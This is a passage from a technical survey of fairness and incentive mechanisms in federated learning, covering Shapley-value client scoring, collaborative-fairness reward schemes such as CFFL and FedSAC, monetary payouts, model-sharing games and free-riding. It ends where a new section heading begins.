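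Huang and colleagues also call the later, average scores unfair, because their Mavericks held more data than other clients. That argument assumes that contribution should follow dataset size, the measure Shapley values are meant to improve on. The low early scores are stronger evidence of unfairness, since no other client could have taught the model the missing class. When the server used Shapley values to choose clients, these low scores meant that it seldom selected the Maverick early on, and the model learned more slowly.

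One correction is to score clients separately for each class. In FedMS, Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, calculate a Shapley value $\phi_i^c$ for client $i$ from the accuracy on each class $c$, and combine them as

$$R_i=\sum_c\beta^c\phi_i^c,\qquad \beta^c=\frac{\exp\left((1-V^c)/T\right)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\left((1-V^{c'})/T\right)}$$

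Here $V^c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, and $T$ sets how strongly the weights favour classes on which the model does badly. A client that helps with a difficult class therefore gets a higher score. The server also uses these scores to choose clients for later rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested FedMS with 50 clients, two of which were Mavericks with one class each. FedMS reached 82.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 73.8% for FedAvg and 74.5% for the best of the other methods. A model that never learned the Mavericks' two digits could not score much above 80%, so FedMS must have learned something from the Mavericks' data. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, from 60.9% under FedAvg to 64.8%. Mavericks also received higher scores than other clients, but the formula is designed to produce that, so the accuracy figures are better evidence. Even so, part of the accuracy gain may come from FedMS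 averaging only the subset of updates that performs best on the validation data.

The correction works only if the server has correctly labelled examples of the rare class. If it has none, that class has no term in the sum, and C's contribution disappears whatever the weights. The weight on a class also falls as the model learns it, so a Maverick earns less once its data has helped the model. Yang and colleagues leave open what happens when an attacker pretends to be a Maverick.

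*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* also scores clients by class, but uses only their updates. This avoids a biased test set, but without trusted examples it is hard to see how the server could tell a rare class from a mislabelled one. The clients could instead agree on a test set before training and publish scores by class or patient group as well as in total, so that C could at least see why its total was low.

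A test set also has to stay secret. Pejo and colleagues showed that a client with a copy of it can tailor its update to the scoring rule. One such attack, carried out over several rounds, raised the attacker's GTG-Shapley score by an average of 236% on the Adult dataset with IID data. Another attack lowered a chosen rival's score and needed only 1–3% of the test set. Both attacks assume that the attacker sees every other client's update before sending its own, so they represent a worst case.

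### Contributions to qualities other than accuracy

Nothing in the Shapley formula requires $v$ to be accuracy. Pejo's 2026 study scored clients on three other qualities as well:

- **Group fairness** is one minus the demographic parity gap.
- **Reliability** is the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input.
- **Resilience** is the share of correct predictions that survive a deliberate attack, which alters the input slightly to cause an error.

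One study measured each client's contribution with leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley, using 4 or 20 clients, on Adult, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. No client ranked first on every quality measured, and some clients that improved accuracy made the model less fair or easier to attack.

Pejo concludes that the other scores are largely independent of the accuracy score, with correlations mostly below 0.1 in size. This holds for all 16 reported correlations with 20 clients, but 11 of the 16 with four clients exceed 0.1 in size, and the correlation between accuracy and resilience is −0.39 on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data. The small correlations with 20 clients may partly reflect noise, because each client's scores are then tiny, and noisy scores will look unrelated even if the underlying contributions are related. The negative correlations on CIFAR-10 are consistent with changes in the model itself,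 whose reliability and resilience fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 as its accuracy rose.

The fairness results are the hardest to generalise. The Adult dataset records people's sex, but CIFAR-10 has no sensitive attribute, so Pejo turned 5% of the pictures grey and treated them as the protected group. The model was almost perfectly fair to this group throughout, so clients could contribute very little to fairness.

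Demographic parity is also an awkward measure to use here because a model that rejects every loan applicant has a gap of zero, and so a perfect fairness score. If that is the model before training, any gap in the trained model lowers the score, and efficiency requires the clients' values to add up to that decrease. At least one client must then have a negative value, and it could be the client whose data enabled the model to distinguish good loans from bad.

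## Rewarding clients in proportion to contribution

A federation can reward contributions with money or with better models. Money paid to one firm is no longer available to the others. But as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) notes, anyone can copy a trained model without limit, so a server could give every client its best model. Instead, methods for collaborative fairness deliberately give worse models to clients that contributed less.

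*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) applies the Shapley value's symmetry axiom to model rewards, so that equal contributors receive equally good models. If a client's data become more useful and nothing else changes, its model should improve. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) adds that a client whose data add no value to any coalition should receive a worthless model. These rules determine which client should get the better model, but not how much better it should be.

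### What the correlation leaves out

The usual test is the correlation that Lyu and colleagues proposed, with each client's standalone accuracy, $x_k$, as its contribution and $y_k$ as the accuracy of its final model:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)(y_k-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k(x_k-\bar x)^2\,\sum_k(y_k-\bar y)^2}}$$

Researchers often multiply $r$ by 100. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, however steep or flat. In the three-client example used for the Shapley value, A, B and C had standalone accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, and a model trained by all three reached 86%. Each of these sets of final accuracies has a correlation of exactly 1:

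| Differences between final models | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 86.0 | 85.9 | 85.8 |
| Moderate | 86 | 76 | 66 |
| Large | 86 | 66 | 46 |

C gets practically the same model as A if the differences are tiny, while B and C would have done better alone if they are large. Standalone training would also score 1, because its final accuracies are the standalone accuracies. Final accuracies of 86%, 86% and 80% score only 0.87, even though they would be better for B and C than the accuracies with moderate differences, and no worse for A.

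The correlation is undefined if every client gets the same model, so FedAvg has no score unless researchers make its models differ. Lyu and colleagues did so by having clients upload and download one after another. FedAvg then scored −50 (out of 100) with ten clients on MNIST and 60 with twenty, which suggests that its scores are mostly noise and that beating them is weak evidence of a method's fairness.

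Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *FedSAC*, criticise the measure with an example of their own. Clients with contributions of 1, 9 and 11 receive models scoring 99, 99.2 and 99.3, and the correlation is 98.97 out of 100 even though the first client contributed almost nothing. Their alternative, bounded collaborative fairness, also requires

$$x_k<y_k<\frac{x_k+\max_j y_j}{2}$$

A client must do better than it would alone, but its gain must be less than half the gap between its performance alone and that of the best model in the federation. This upper limit can't apply to the client with the best model, because that client would then have to do worse than it would alone. The limit is severe for other clients. In the same example, the client that contributed 9 could score at most 54.15, while the client that contributed 11 kept its 99.3.

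### Limiting what a client may download

CFFL (Collaborative Fair Federated Learning), which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2020, never sends out a complete shared model. Each client keeps its own model and downloads part of the combined update, depending on its reputation. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains its model and uploads the changes to its parameters, either all of them or only the largest tenth.
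2. The server tests each client's changes separately on a validation set.
3. It divides the client's validation accuracy by the total for all clients to get a share $s_k$, and computes $\sinh(5s_k)$, which widens the gaps between clients. It averages the result with the client's previous reputation and rescales all the reputations to add up to 1.
4. It expels any client whose reputation is below a set threshold, such as a third of the average.
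5. It combines the clients' changes and lets client $k$ download the largest of them, up to this fraction of the total:

$$\frac{c_k}{\max_j c_j}\cdot\frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

Here $c_k$ is the client's reputation and $n_k$ is the size of its dataset. If clients differ in how many classes they hold, the number of classes replaces $n_k$.

Suppose three hospitals with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 records have validation accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% in every round. The two smaller hospitals' reputations settle at 80% and 49% of the largest hospital's. After the adjustment for size, they may download only 15% and 3% of the changes. Most of this reduction comes from the number of records rather than the measured quality of the updates.

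Lyu and colleagues tested CFFL on MNIST and the Adult census data with 5, 10 and 20 clients. Correlations were between 96 and 100 on MNIST and between 80 and 99 on Adult. With 20 clients on MNIST, the best client's model was 93.3% accurate, compared with 90.6% for standalone training and 96.3% for FedAvg. On both datasets, and at every number of clients tested, the client that CFFL rewarded most would have had a better model under FedAvg. A large bank might still prefer CFFL if it cares more about its lead over smaller banks than about its own accuracy.

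CFFL does not guarantee that clients get a more accurate model than they would by training alone. Clients did better in nearly all of these tests, but in one setting on the Adult dataset, the best client's accuracy was 0.04 points lower than when it trained alone.

CGSV (cosine gradient Shapley value), from *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), does not use the validation set. It scores each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the combined update, and clients with higher scores may download more of the combined update. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) had already proposed a reputation scheme meant to provide collaborative fairness and protection against attacks.

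In the earlier example of two clients with similarities of 0.97 and −0.40, the smaller client would receive little or nothing. CGSV can also give even the best client a less accurate model than it could train alone. When Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unequally among ten clients, no model under CGSV was more than 34.6% accurate, while the best standalone model reached 41.2%.

Wang and colleagues argue that the rewards in CFFL and CGSV make the combined update less useful. Clients receive different updates as rewards, so their models grow apart, and a change that improves one client's model may not improve another's.

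### Giving clients smaller models

FedSAC keeps the models compatible by giving every client a piece of the same network:

1. The server measures each neuron's importance by setting its parameters to zero and recording how much the loss on validation data rises. It rescales these figures to add up to 100.
2. It gives client $k$ a reputation $r_k=100\,e^{\beta x_k}/\max_j e^{\beta x_j}$, where $x_k$ is the client's standalone accuracy.
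3. Starting with the least important neuron, it adds neurons to the client's submodel until their total importance reaches $r_k$. The client with the highest standalone accuracy gets the whole network.
4. Clients train their submodels, and the server averages each parameter over the clients that had it.

Suppose a network has five neurons with importances of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40. A client with a reputation of 37 gets the three least important neurons, which hold only 30% of the total importance. Assigning the least important neurons first lets weak clients train a large part of the network without receiving the most important neurons.

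The operator chooses $\beta$, which sets the size of the penalty. A client 10 percentage points behind the leader has a reputation of 90 if $\beta=1$, 37 if $\beta=10$ and 8 if $\beta=25$. Wang and colleagues used values from 1 to 25 and found that smaller ones gave higher accuracy.

They tested FedSAC on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with five ways of dividing each dataset among ten clients. In all 15 settings, the correlation was at least 95.7 and the best client's accuracy was slightly higher than under FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 with unequal dataset sizes, for example, it was 48.6% against 48.4%. FedSAC therefore avoids CFFL's problem of making the top contributor worse off.

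FedSAC sets rewards by standalone accuracy and the test then compares them with standalone accuracy, so the high correlations are less impressive than they look. In the same experiments, q-FFL, which aims to make accuracy more even, scored 98.7 on CIFAR-10 when clients held different numbers of classes. That was higher than CFFL, CGSV and FedAVE, which all reward contribution.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a client with a higher reputation gets a model with a lower loss. Their proof requires the loss to be $L$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex with $L\le\mu$. Since $\mu$ can never exceed $L$, the two must be equal, so the loss must be a quadratic that curves equally in every direction. No neural network has such a loss. Even where the theorem holds, it establishes only the order of the clients' losses and does not guarantee that any client gets a better model than its standalone one.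 The evidence that clients do get better models comes from experiments.

Aequa, which Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar proposed in 2025, uses slimmable networks. A slimmable network still works, with some loss of accuracy, when a client runs only part of the width of each layer. The federation can train one such network and give each client a width that matches its contribution. Slimming alone does not guarantee that a client's narrow version is better than the model it could have trained by itself.

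### When clients' inputs differ

These methods were developed mainly for clients with different amounts of data or different labels. In *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, Yu and colleagues tested them on clients whose datasets differ in size and in what the inputs look like, a combination they call imbalanced covariate shift. The pancreatic cancer records described earlier, with US states as the clients, cover 259,480 patients, 98,135 of whom developed the disease. The table gives the correlation (out of 100) and the accuracy in per cent.

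| Method | Correlation | Best client | Average client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | – | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| FedAvg | −12.6 | 74.8 | 70.1 |
| CFFL | 52.6 | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| CGSV | 46.4 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| FedAVE | 38.2 | 75.7 | 69.2 |
| FedSAC | 70.5 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
| FedAKD | 78.4 | 79.0 | 71.2 |

FedAKD is Yu and colleagues' own method. They also tested four methods designed for differences in inputs, which had average accuracies of 69.1% to 70.1%. All nine existing federated methods had lower average accuracy than standalone training, so under each one at least one state would have done better training alone. Of the nine, FedSAC had the highest correlation and the lowest average accuracy.

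FedAKD uses knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, instead of calculating contribution scores. Each client has its own model and a copy of the shared model. The client's model first learns from the shared model and all of the client's records. The shared copy then learns from the client's model, but only on records that the client's model classifies correctly. The server averages the shared copies as in FedAvg.

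Yu and colleagues chose this filter because correctly classified records looked much alike across states, while misclassified ones differed widely. Without the filter, average accuracy fell from 71.2% to 70.7% and the correlation from 78.4 to 66.0. But the filter could disadvantage unusual patients. If a state's model misclassifies them, their records never reach the shared model directly, even though they may be the cases where the state most needs help.

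On CIFAR-10, with ten clients and artificial differences between their images, FedAKD averaged 67.6% to 71.0% accuracy, compared with 45.4% to 50.0% for standalone training. Its correlations were between 81 and 88. In one setting, CFFL averaged 46.1%, below the 47.3% of standalone training. The theory behind FedAKD covers only the convergence of the shared model for a simple linear classifier, so it does not guarantee that clients will do better than they would alone.

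Whether FedAKD rewards contribution is also debatable. Clients keep their own models and test them on their own data, so a client with easy data will tend to have high accuracy both before and after joining. That alone can produce a high correlation between the two. The stronger evidence for FedAKD is its average accuracy on the health records, which was 0.8 points higher than with standalone training.

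CoRe-Fed uses the term collaborative fairness for something else. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026), in *CoRe-Fed*, give every client the same model and adjust how much influence each has on it. Clients send the server their updates and an average embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the model represents their data. Client $k$'s weight is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{f_k}\right)^{\gamma}\sigma(k_0\,\rho_k)$$

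where $f_k$ is the fraction of recent rounds in which the client took part, $\rho_k$ is the cosine similarity between its adjusted embedding and the average one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constants $\gamma$ and $k_0$ set how much each factor matters. With $\gamma=2$, a client that trained in one of the last five rounds gets 25 times the weight of an equally similar client that trained in all five. With $k_0=2$, raising the similarity from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by less than 1.8. CoRe-Fed mainly favours clients that were absent, which is nearly the reverse of paying for contribution.

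Mukhtiar and colleagues tested CoRe-Fed with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, and moderately skewed labels ($\alpha=0.5$). On Fashion-MNIST, CoRe-Fed reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for q-FedAvg, the best of five baselines. On CIFAR-10, it reached 72.2%, compared with 68.1% for FedMDFG, a method that looks for updates that help all clients. They measured fairness by how close clients' models were to the shared model, and CoRe-Fed's were the closest. On CIFAR-10, the average angle between clients' models and the shared model was 0.43 radians for CoRe-Fed and 0.70 for q-FedAvg. These results are not evidence about rewards, because the tests did not include CFFL, CGSV or FedSAC and did not compare what clients received with what they had contributed.

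### Paying in money

If the federation rewards clients with money, every client can keep the best model. Suppose the 86% model in the three-client example earns €36,000, and the clients divide the money in proportion to their Shapley values of 20, 11 and 5. A receives €20,000, B €11,000 and C €5,000. *Towards Value-Constrained Credit Assignment in Fully Delegated AI Cooperatives* (2026) proposes a similar rule for sharing revenue among AI agents, with a setting that can make the differences in payment larger than proportional. If the three clients squared their Shapley values before dividing the money, A would receive about €26,400 and C about €1,600.

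Lyu and colleagues describe several older rules. Under one of them, each client earns the value it adds to the group of clients that joined before it. If A joins first, then B and then C, A earns €30,000, B €4,000 and C €2,000. If they join in the reverse order, A earns only €12,000. The Shapley value avoids this dependence on order.

All these rules assume there is money to divide, but a model earns nothing until the federation has trained it and found a use for it. In 2020, Han Yu and colleagues designed the Federated Learning Incentivizer to handle this delay. It pays clients in instalments as revenue arrives and tracks each client's regret, the difference between what the client should have received and what it has received so far. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* explains that the scheme also accounts for how long each client has waited.

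Taik and colleagues list its three criteria for fairness: a client's payment should rise with its contribution, differences in regret between clients should be small, and regret should vary as little as possible. The survey describes the last as limiting inequity between points in time.

Suppose A, B and C are owed €20,000, €11,000 and €5,000, and the first instalment is €12,000. If the federation divided it in proportion to these debts, A would still be owed about €13,300 and C about €3,300. To make the remaining debts as equal as possible, the federation would instead pay A €10,500, B €1,500 and C nothing. A and B would then each be owed €9,500 and C €5,000. If later instalments followed the same rule, C could wait a long time for its first payment. Taking waiting time into account prevents this, because C's claim grows with every instalment it misses.

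*A Sustainable Incentive Scheme for Federated Learning*, the journal version of the proposal, compares the scheme with five other ways of sharing payments. The scheme attracted clients with high-quality data and produced the highest expected revenue. That advantage matters only where a model earns money, and a federation of public hospitals may have no revenue to share. Wang and colleagues add that model quality is hard to price.

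### Who bears the cost of a worse model

Taik and colleagues object to rewarding contribution at all when clients have unequal resources. A client may contribute little because it serves a poor area, has few staff to label its records or treats patients who differ from those of other clients. It then gets a worse model or less money, which makes it harder to catch up. In healthcare and finance, a worse model harms the client's patients or customers.

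In the three-client example, C's standalone accuracy is 60% and the best model's is 86%, so under Wang and colleagues' bound C's model must be less than 73% accurate. If C is a hospital that uses its model on 1,000 patients, it will get at least 130 more wrong predictions than it would with the best model. Giving C the best model would require no additional training, because that model already exists.

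Defenders of these methods often point to free-riders. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, CFFL always expelled a client that uploaded random numbers. Taik and colleagues reply that this is a security problem, and that security research at least recognises the danger of punishing honest clients by mistake, whereas papers on collaborative fairness tend to present exclusion as deserved. It is difficult to separate free-riders from honest clients with CFFL's threshold, because a client with pictures of only one digit also does badly on a validation set with all ten. For the experiment that included such clients, Lyu and colleagues halved the threshold to a sixth of the average reputation after trying different values.

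Competing firms have a better case for unequal models. Suppose A is a large bank that would leave rather than give its rivals an equal model. Without A, B and C could reach only 74%, so C's customers would be better served by a 78% model that keeps A in the federation than by equal treatment that drives A out. This argument does not justify giving C the 66% model from the table, because C could build a better one with B. Taik and colleagues accept that unequal rewards can be reasonable between firms of similar power. Even then, the weaker model harms the small bank's customers, for instance when it leads the bank to wrongly refuse them a loan.

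Guaranteeing a minimum model quality would limit the damage. The minimum could be each client's standalone accuracy, but this would give the least protection to clients with the least data, since their standalone models are the worst. C would be guaranteed only 60%. A federation of hospitals could instead decide what accuracy is safe for patients and vary rewards only above that level. With a minimum of 84%, the clients could receive models of 86%, 85% and 84%, and the correlation would still be 1. A minimum for everyone conflicts with the rule that a client with useless data should get a worthless model. However, hospitals seem to have a good reason to reject that rule, since it would give a newly opened clinic with no records nothing of value.

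Rewards can also depend on time. In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed that existing rewards favor clients that already have more resources and discourage those with few from taking part. Their method is for clients that keep collecting new data. It first estimates contributions and then sets rewards, aiming to make all clients' models equally good in the long run. Large contributors then benefit mostly by getting a good model sooner. This temporary lead may be enough reward for a bank. If the clients are hospitals, however, patients at those that contribute less are still diagnosed with a worse model until it catches up.

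Paying clients in money avoids this delay, provided the money does not come from the clients that need the model most. If clients paid each other according to how much they gained, C, whose accuracy rises by 26 points, would have to pay A, whose accuracy rises by 6, so a hospital with little data would be paying a better-resourced one. Where the model earns no revenue, rewarding the large hospitals for their data while giving every hospital the best model would require money from a public body or another outside funder.

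## When a client gains by joining

Rewards matter only if clients take part, and some clients would do better by training alone. Joining a federation gives a client more data, which reduces random error. But the other clients' data come from different populations, so the shared model may fit the client's own population less closely. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) calculates how the two effects balance in a simple task where each client estimates an average for its own population, such as the mean length of stay at a hospital.

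### Random error against mismatch

Let client $j$ have $n_j$ records and a true mean $\theta_j$. Single records have noise of variance $\mu$, and true means vary between clients with variance $\sigma^2$. If the client works alone, the average of its records, $\hat\theta_j$, has an expected squared error of $\mu/n_j$. A federation with $N$ records in total instead weights all the clients' averages by dataset size, as FedAvg does. For client $j$, the error of this combined estimate $\hat\theta$ is

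$$\hat\theta-\theta_j=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N}(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{n_i}{N}(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

The first sum is random error. Each $\hat\theta_i$ has variance $\mu/n_i$, so the sum has variance $\sum_i (n_i/N)^2\mu/n_i=\mu/N$. The second sum is mismatch. Every other client's true mean appears in it with coefficient $n_i/N$, and $\theta_j$ appears with coefficient $-(N-n_j)/N$. The true means are independent, so the squares of these coefficients add up, and the expected squared error is

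$$\frac{\mu}{N}+\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}n_i^2+(N-n_j)^2}{N^2}$$

Take $\mu=10$ and two clients with 5 and 25 records:

| | Client with 5 records | Client with 25 records |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Together, $\sigma^2=1$ | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| Together, $\sigma^2=2$ | 3.11 | 0.44 |

Joining reduces the random error to 0.33 for both clients. With $\sigma^2=1$, mismatch adds 1.39 to the small client's error and 0.06 to the large client's, because five sixths of the records belong to the large client, but both still gain by joining. With $\sigma^2=2$, the error from mismatch doubles, and both do better alone.

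Comparing the formula with $\mu/n_j$ shows that two clients always gain or lose together by joining. Both gain if $2n_1n_2/(n_1+n_2)$ is below $\mu/\sigma^2$, and both lose if it is above. In the example this quantity is 8.3, so both clients gain when $\mu/\sigma^2$ is 10 and lose when it is 5.

These errors are averages over all possible pairs of clients. A particular pair can get worse estimates by joining, even with $\sigma^2=1$, if their true means are more than about 1.55 apart. If true means follow a normal distribution, about 27% of pairs are that far apart. The model assumes that a client doesn't know how unusual it is, so a hospital with unusual patients could reasonably join and end up with a worse estimate.

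Personalisation makes joining much more attractive. Suppose each client can choose how much weight to give the other's average. With $\sigma^2=1$, the small client does best by putting 55% of the weight on its own average and 45% on the other's. Its error falls to 1.09, and the large client's falls to 0.36. Even with $\sigma^2=2$, both clients now gain. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if each client chooses the best separate weight for every other client, its expected error is lowest in the full federation. To find these weights, though, clients would have to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$.

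### Which coalitions hold together

With three or more clients, the choice is also about partners. Suppose that A and B have 5 records each and C has 25, with $\mu=10$, $\sigma^2=1$ and one shared estimate per coalition. The expected errors are:

| Coalitions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
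| All three together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

An arrangement is core-stable if no group of clients could all do better by forming their own coalition. Core stability here concerns who trains with whom, not which model a federation should choose. Grouping all three clients is not stable, because C would leave. Pairing B with C is not stable either, because A and B would both do better as a pair. The only stable arrangement pairs A with B and leaves C on its own. C would do better with one small partner, but the small clients prefer each other.

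When all clients have the same number of records, the threshold is $\mu/\sigma^2$, which is 10 records per client here. Only the full federation is core-stable below this threshold, and every client works alone above it. Three clients with 5 records each have an error of 1.33 together and 2.00 alone. With 25 records each, their error is 0.80 together and 0.40 alone. Clinics that gain from a federation when they have few records may therefore leave as they collect more, unless it gives them personalised models.

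One departure can also set off others. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a case where the client with the most data gains nothing from the rest and leaves. The next largest had joined only for that client's data, so it leaves too, and so on until nobody collaborates. In *Unravelling in collaborative learning*, clients' private information can make a federation collapse in a similar way. Payments solve this problem, and where they are impossible, a mechanism using probabilistic verification makes the full federation an equilibrium with high probability.

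### How unequal the errors can be

In this model, a smaller client always has a higher expected error than a larger one in the same coalition. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) bounds this gap in terms of egalitarian fairness, which is related to performance fairness and is measured by the ratio between two clients' errors. If the largest client has at most $c\,\mu/\sigma^2$ records, this ratio cannot exceed $2c+1$.

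The worst case is a tiny client that joins one large client with $n$ records. The large client's error is about $\mu/n$, as if it were alone. The tiny client effectively receives the large client's estimate, with an error of $\mu/n+2\sigma^2$. The ratio of their errors is $1+2n\sigma^2/\mu$, which is $2c+1$ when $n=c\,\mu/\sigma^2$. For the clients with 5 and 25 records, $c=2.5$ and the limit is 6. Their actual ratio is 4.4, slightly better than the ratio of 5 when they work alone. The limit grows with the size of the largest client, so it is a weak bound for a federation with one very large hospital.

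Proportional fairness here compares clients' errors with their dataset sizes, which is different from PropFair's bargaining idea. When two clients work alone, one with a fifth of the other's records has five times its error. Federation never worsens the small client's relative position if each client uses the best personalised weights. A single shared estimate can worsen it, but only if some client would do better alone. For example, with $\mu=10$ and $\sigma^2=1$, clients with 6 and 40 records that share an estimate have errors in the ratio 6.89, while their sizes are in the ratio 6.67. The large client's error is 0.251, and it would be 0.250 if that client left.

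Voluntary participation therefore protects small clients to some extent. A large bank that wants its advantage over other clients to match the amount of data it holds will see this as a drawback. These results apply to estimating means, and to linear regression when clients have many more records than variables. No such formula exists for the neural networks used in most federations, so the thresholds are better treated as a guide to the direction of the effects than as values to calculate.

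### Why clients collect less data

The error formula assumes each client's dataset is fixed. If clients choose how much data to collect or label, a shared model gives them a reason to collect or label less. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) defines the payoff of a client that collects $m$ records as $a(m)-cm$, where $a(m)$ is the accuracy of the client's model and $c$ is the cost per record in units of accuracy.

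One of their accuracy curves is $a(m)=a_{\max}-2\sqrt{k/m}$, where $k$ measures the difficulty of the task. Let $a_{\max}=0.95$ and $k=1$, and let the cost per record be $c=0.001$. A client working alone stops at 100 records, because the next one would add less accuracy than it costs. Its model is 75% accurate, and its payoff is $0.75-0.10=0.65$.

In an ordinary federation, two such clients would both get the model trained on all the data. Once they have 100 records between them, neither has a reason to collect another, so the total stays at 100 and the accuracy at 75%. The same would be true with a thousand clients. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no client can do better by changing only its own choice. If collection costs differ, the client with the lowest cost collects all the data. If the task is too expensive for any client alone, nobody collects any data.

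Free-riding does not make these clients worse off, but it leaves them with a less accurate model than they could have. If they split the work, each collects 50 records and its payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.70. Their combined payoff would be highest with about 159 records, which would give 79% accuracy and a payoff of 0.71 each, but neither will collect the extra records without some assurance that the other will too.

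Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, instead assume that clients want to reach a target accuracy with as few records as possible. An arrangement is stable if no client could contribute less and still reach its target. To see how far FedAvg is from stability, they simulated four clients that classify handwritten letters and aim for 70% accuracy. One client, chosen at random, used only a quarter of its training data. Under FedAvg, it still reached the target by the tenth pass in 94% of runs, compared with 45% under a method that lowers a client's workload once it has met its target. FedAvg therefore left room for free-riding, though the experiment does not show whether real clients would do it.

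### Tying accuracy to contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues restore the incentive with what they call accuracy shaping. For a client in the example, the server's offer has three parts:

1. For the first 100 records, the client gets a model only as good as its own data would support.
2. For each further record, accuracy rises by slightly more than 0.001, so collecting it is worth the cost.
3. Once this rising accuracy reaches that of a model trained on everyone's data, the client gets the full model.

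With two clients, each collects 200 records, and the model trained on all 400 is 85% accurate. As more clients join, each one's contribution rises towards 300 records. No client receives a degraded model at this equilibrium, because the threat of one is enough to make them contribute. By contrast, CFFL and similar methods give weaker models to clients that contribute less.

However, each client's payoff is $0.85-0.20=0.65$, the same as it had alone, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the two are always equal. The whole benefit of collaboration goes into more data and a better model. Both clients would prefer ordinary free-riding, which gives each a payoff of 0.70. The case for accuracy shaping therefore depends on benefits to the model's users that the clients' payoffs leave out, such as fewer accidents in the self-driving car example.

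The proof also makes the strong assumptions that every record is equally useful to every client, that the server knows the accuracy curve and each client's costs, and that nobody submits fake data. The assumption about costs matters most for fairness. If the server knows only that a client's costs are either high or low, a client with low costs can claim to have high ones. To prevent this, the server may have to give a worse model to clients whose costs really are high, such as a clinic with few staff to label its scans.

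### When clients' data differ

When clients' data differ, there may be no equilibrium. In a simplified version of an example from Blum and colleagues, client A's data are enough for A and B to reach their targets, B's data are enough for B and C, and C's data are enough for C and A. If A and B collect data, all three clients reach their targets. But B can stop, since A's data serve it. C then has to start, which lets A stop, and the cycle never ends. Even when an equilibrium exists, it can need on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ times as many records as the arrangement with the fewest records, where $k$ is the number of clients. This happens when one client's data would help everyone but that client can easily meet its own target with other clients' data.

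*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) gives another example. Almost all of Alice's cases are of type A and almost all of Bob's are of type B, but each sees the other type 2% of the time and needs a model that handles both. Together they would probably need just one record each. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 50 records on average to see a case of type B. This is also an equilibrium, because Bob can't reduce his contribution any further and Alice can't reach her target with fewer records.

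They propose a planner that tells each client how many records to collect and pays exactly what those records cost. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, but a linear program can find one whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The planner has to rely on clients' descriptions of their own data. Because it covers each client's costs under any plan, lying cannot save a client money and might leave it with a model that misses its target.

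The planner has to fund these payments, though it can recover some of the money through fixed fees. Procaccia and colleagues show for two clients that, under certain conditions, essentially no other payment rule of this kind keeps clients honest. The planner must also know the cost of a record and be able to check that clients deliver what it asked for.

Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026), clients with stricter privacy requirements add more noise to their data, and payments make the contributions that maximize total welfare a Nash equilibrium. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) builds on an older scheme in which clients pay one another, so no outside funder is needed. Clients adjust their contributions from round to round, so the paper examines whether taking part stays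 worthwhile for each client during this adjustment as well as after contributions settle.

### Clients that lie about their data

A client can also invent records, or submit the same ones twice, to earn a larger reward. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) bases rewards on a statistical comparison between datasets, which makes honest reporting approximately an equilibrium. I expect such comparisons to work less well when honest clients have different data, since a hospital with unusual patients could look as if it had invented its records.

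*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines Shapley values with a validation set that the clients never see. A client then maximises its expected reward by submitting data that reflect what it really knows. The proof covers Bayesian models and assumes that someone holds a suitable validation set.

*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme in which every client gains at equilibrium, even though collection costs differ and clients may fabricate data. The paper also proves that, in this setting, no nontrivial scheme can guarantee that honesty is a client's best choice, or that the client gains, regardless of what the others do, so each client's protection depends on the others behaving as the theory expects.

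### What tests have covered

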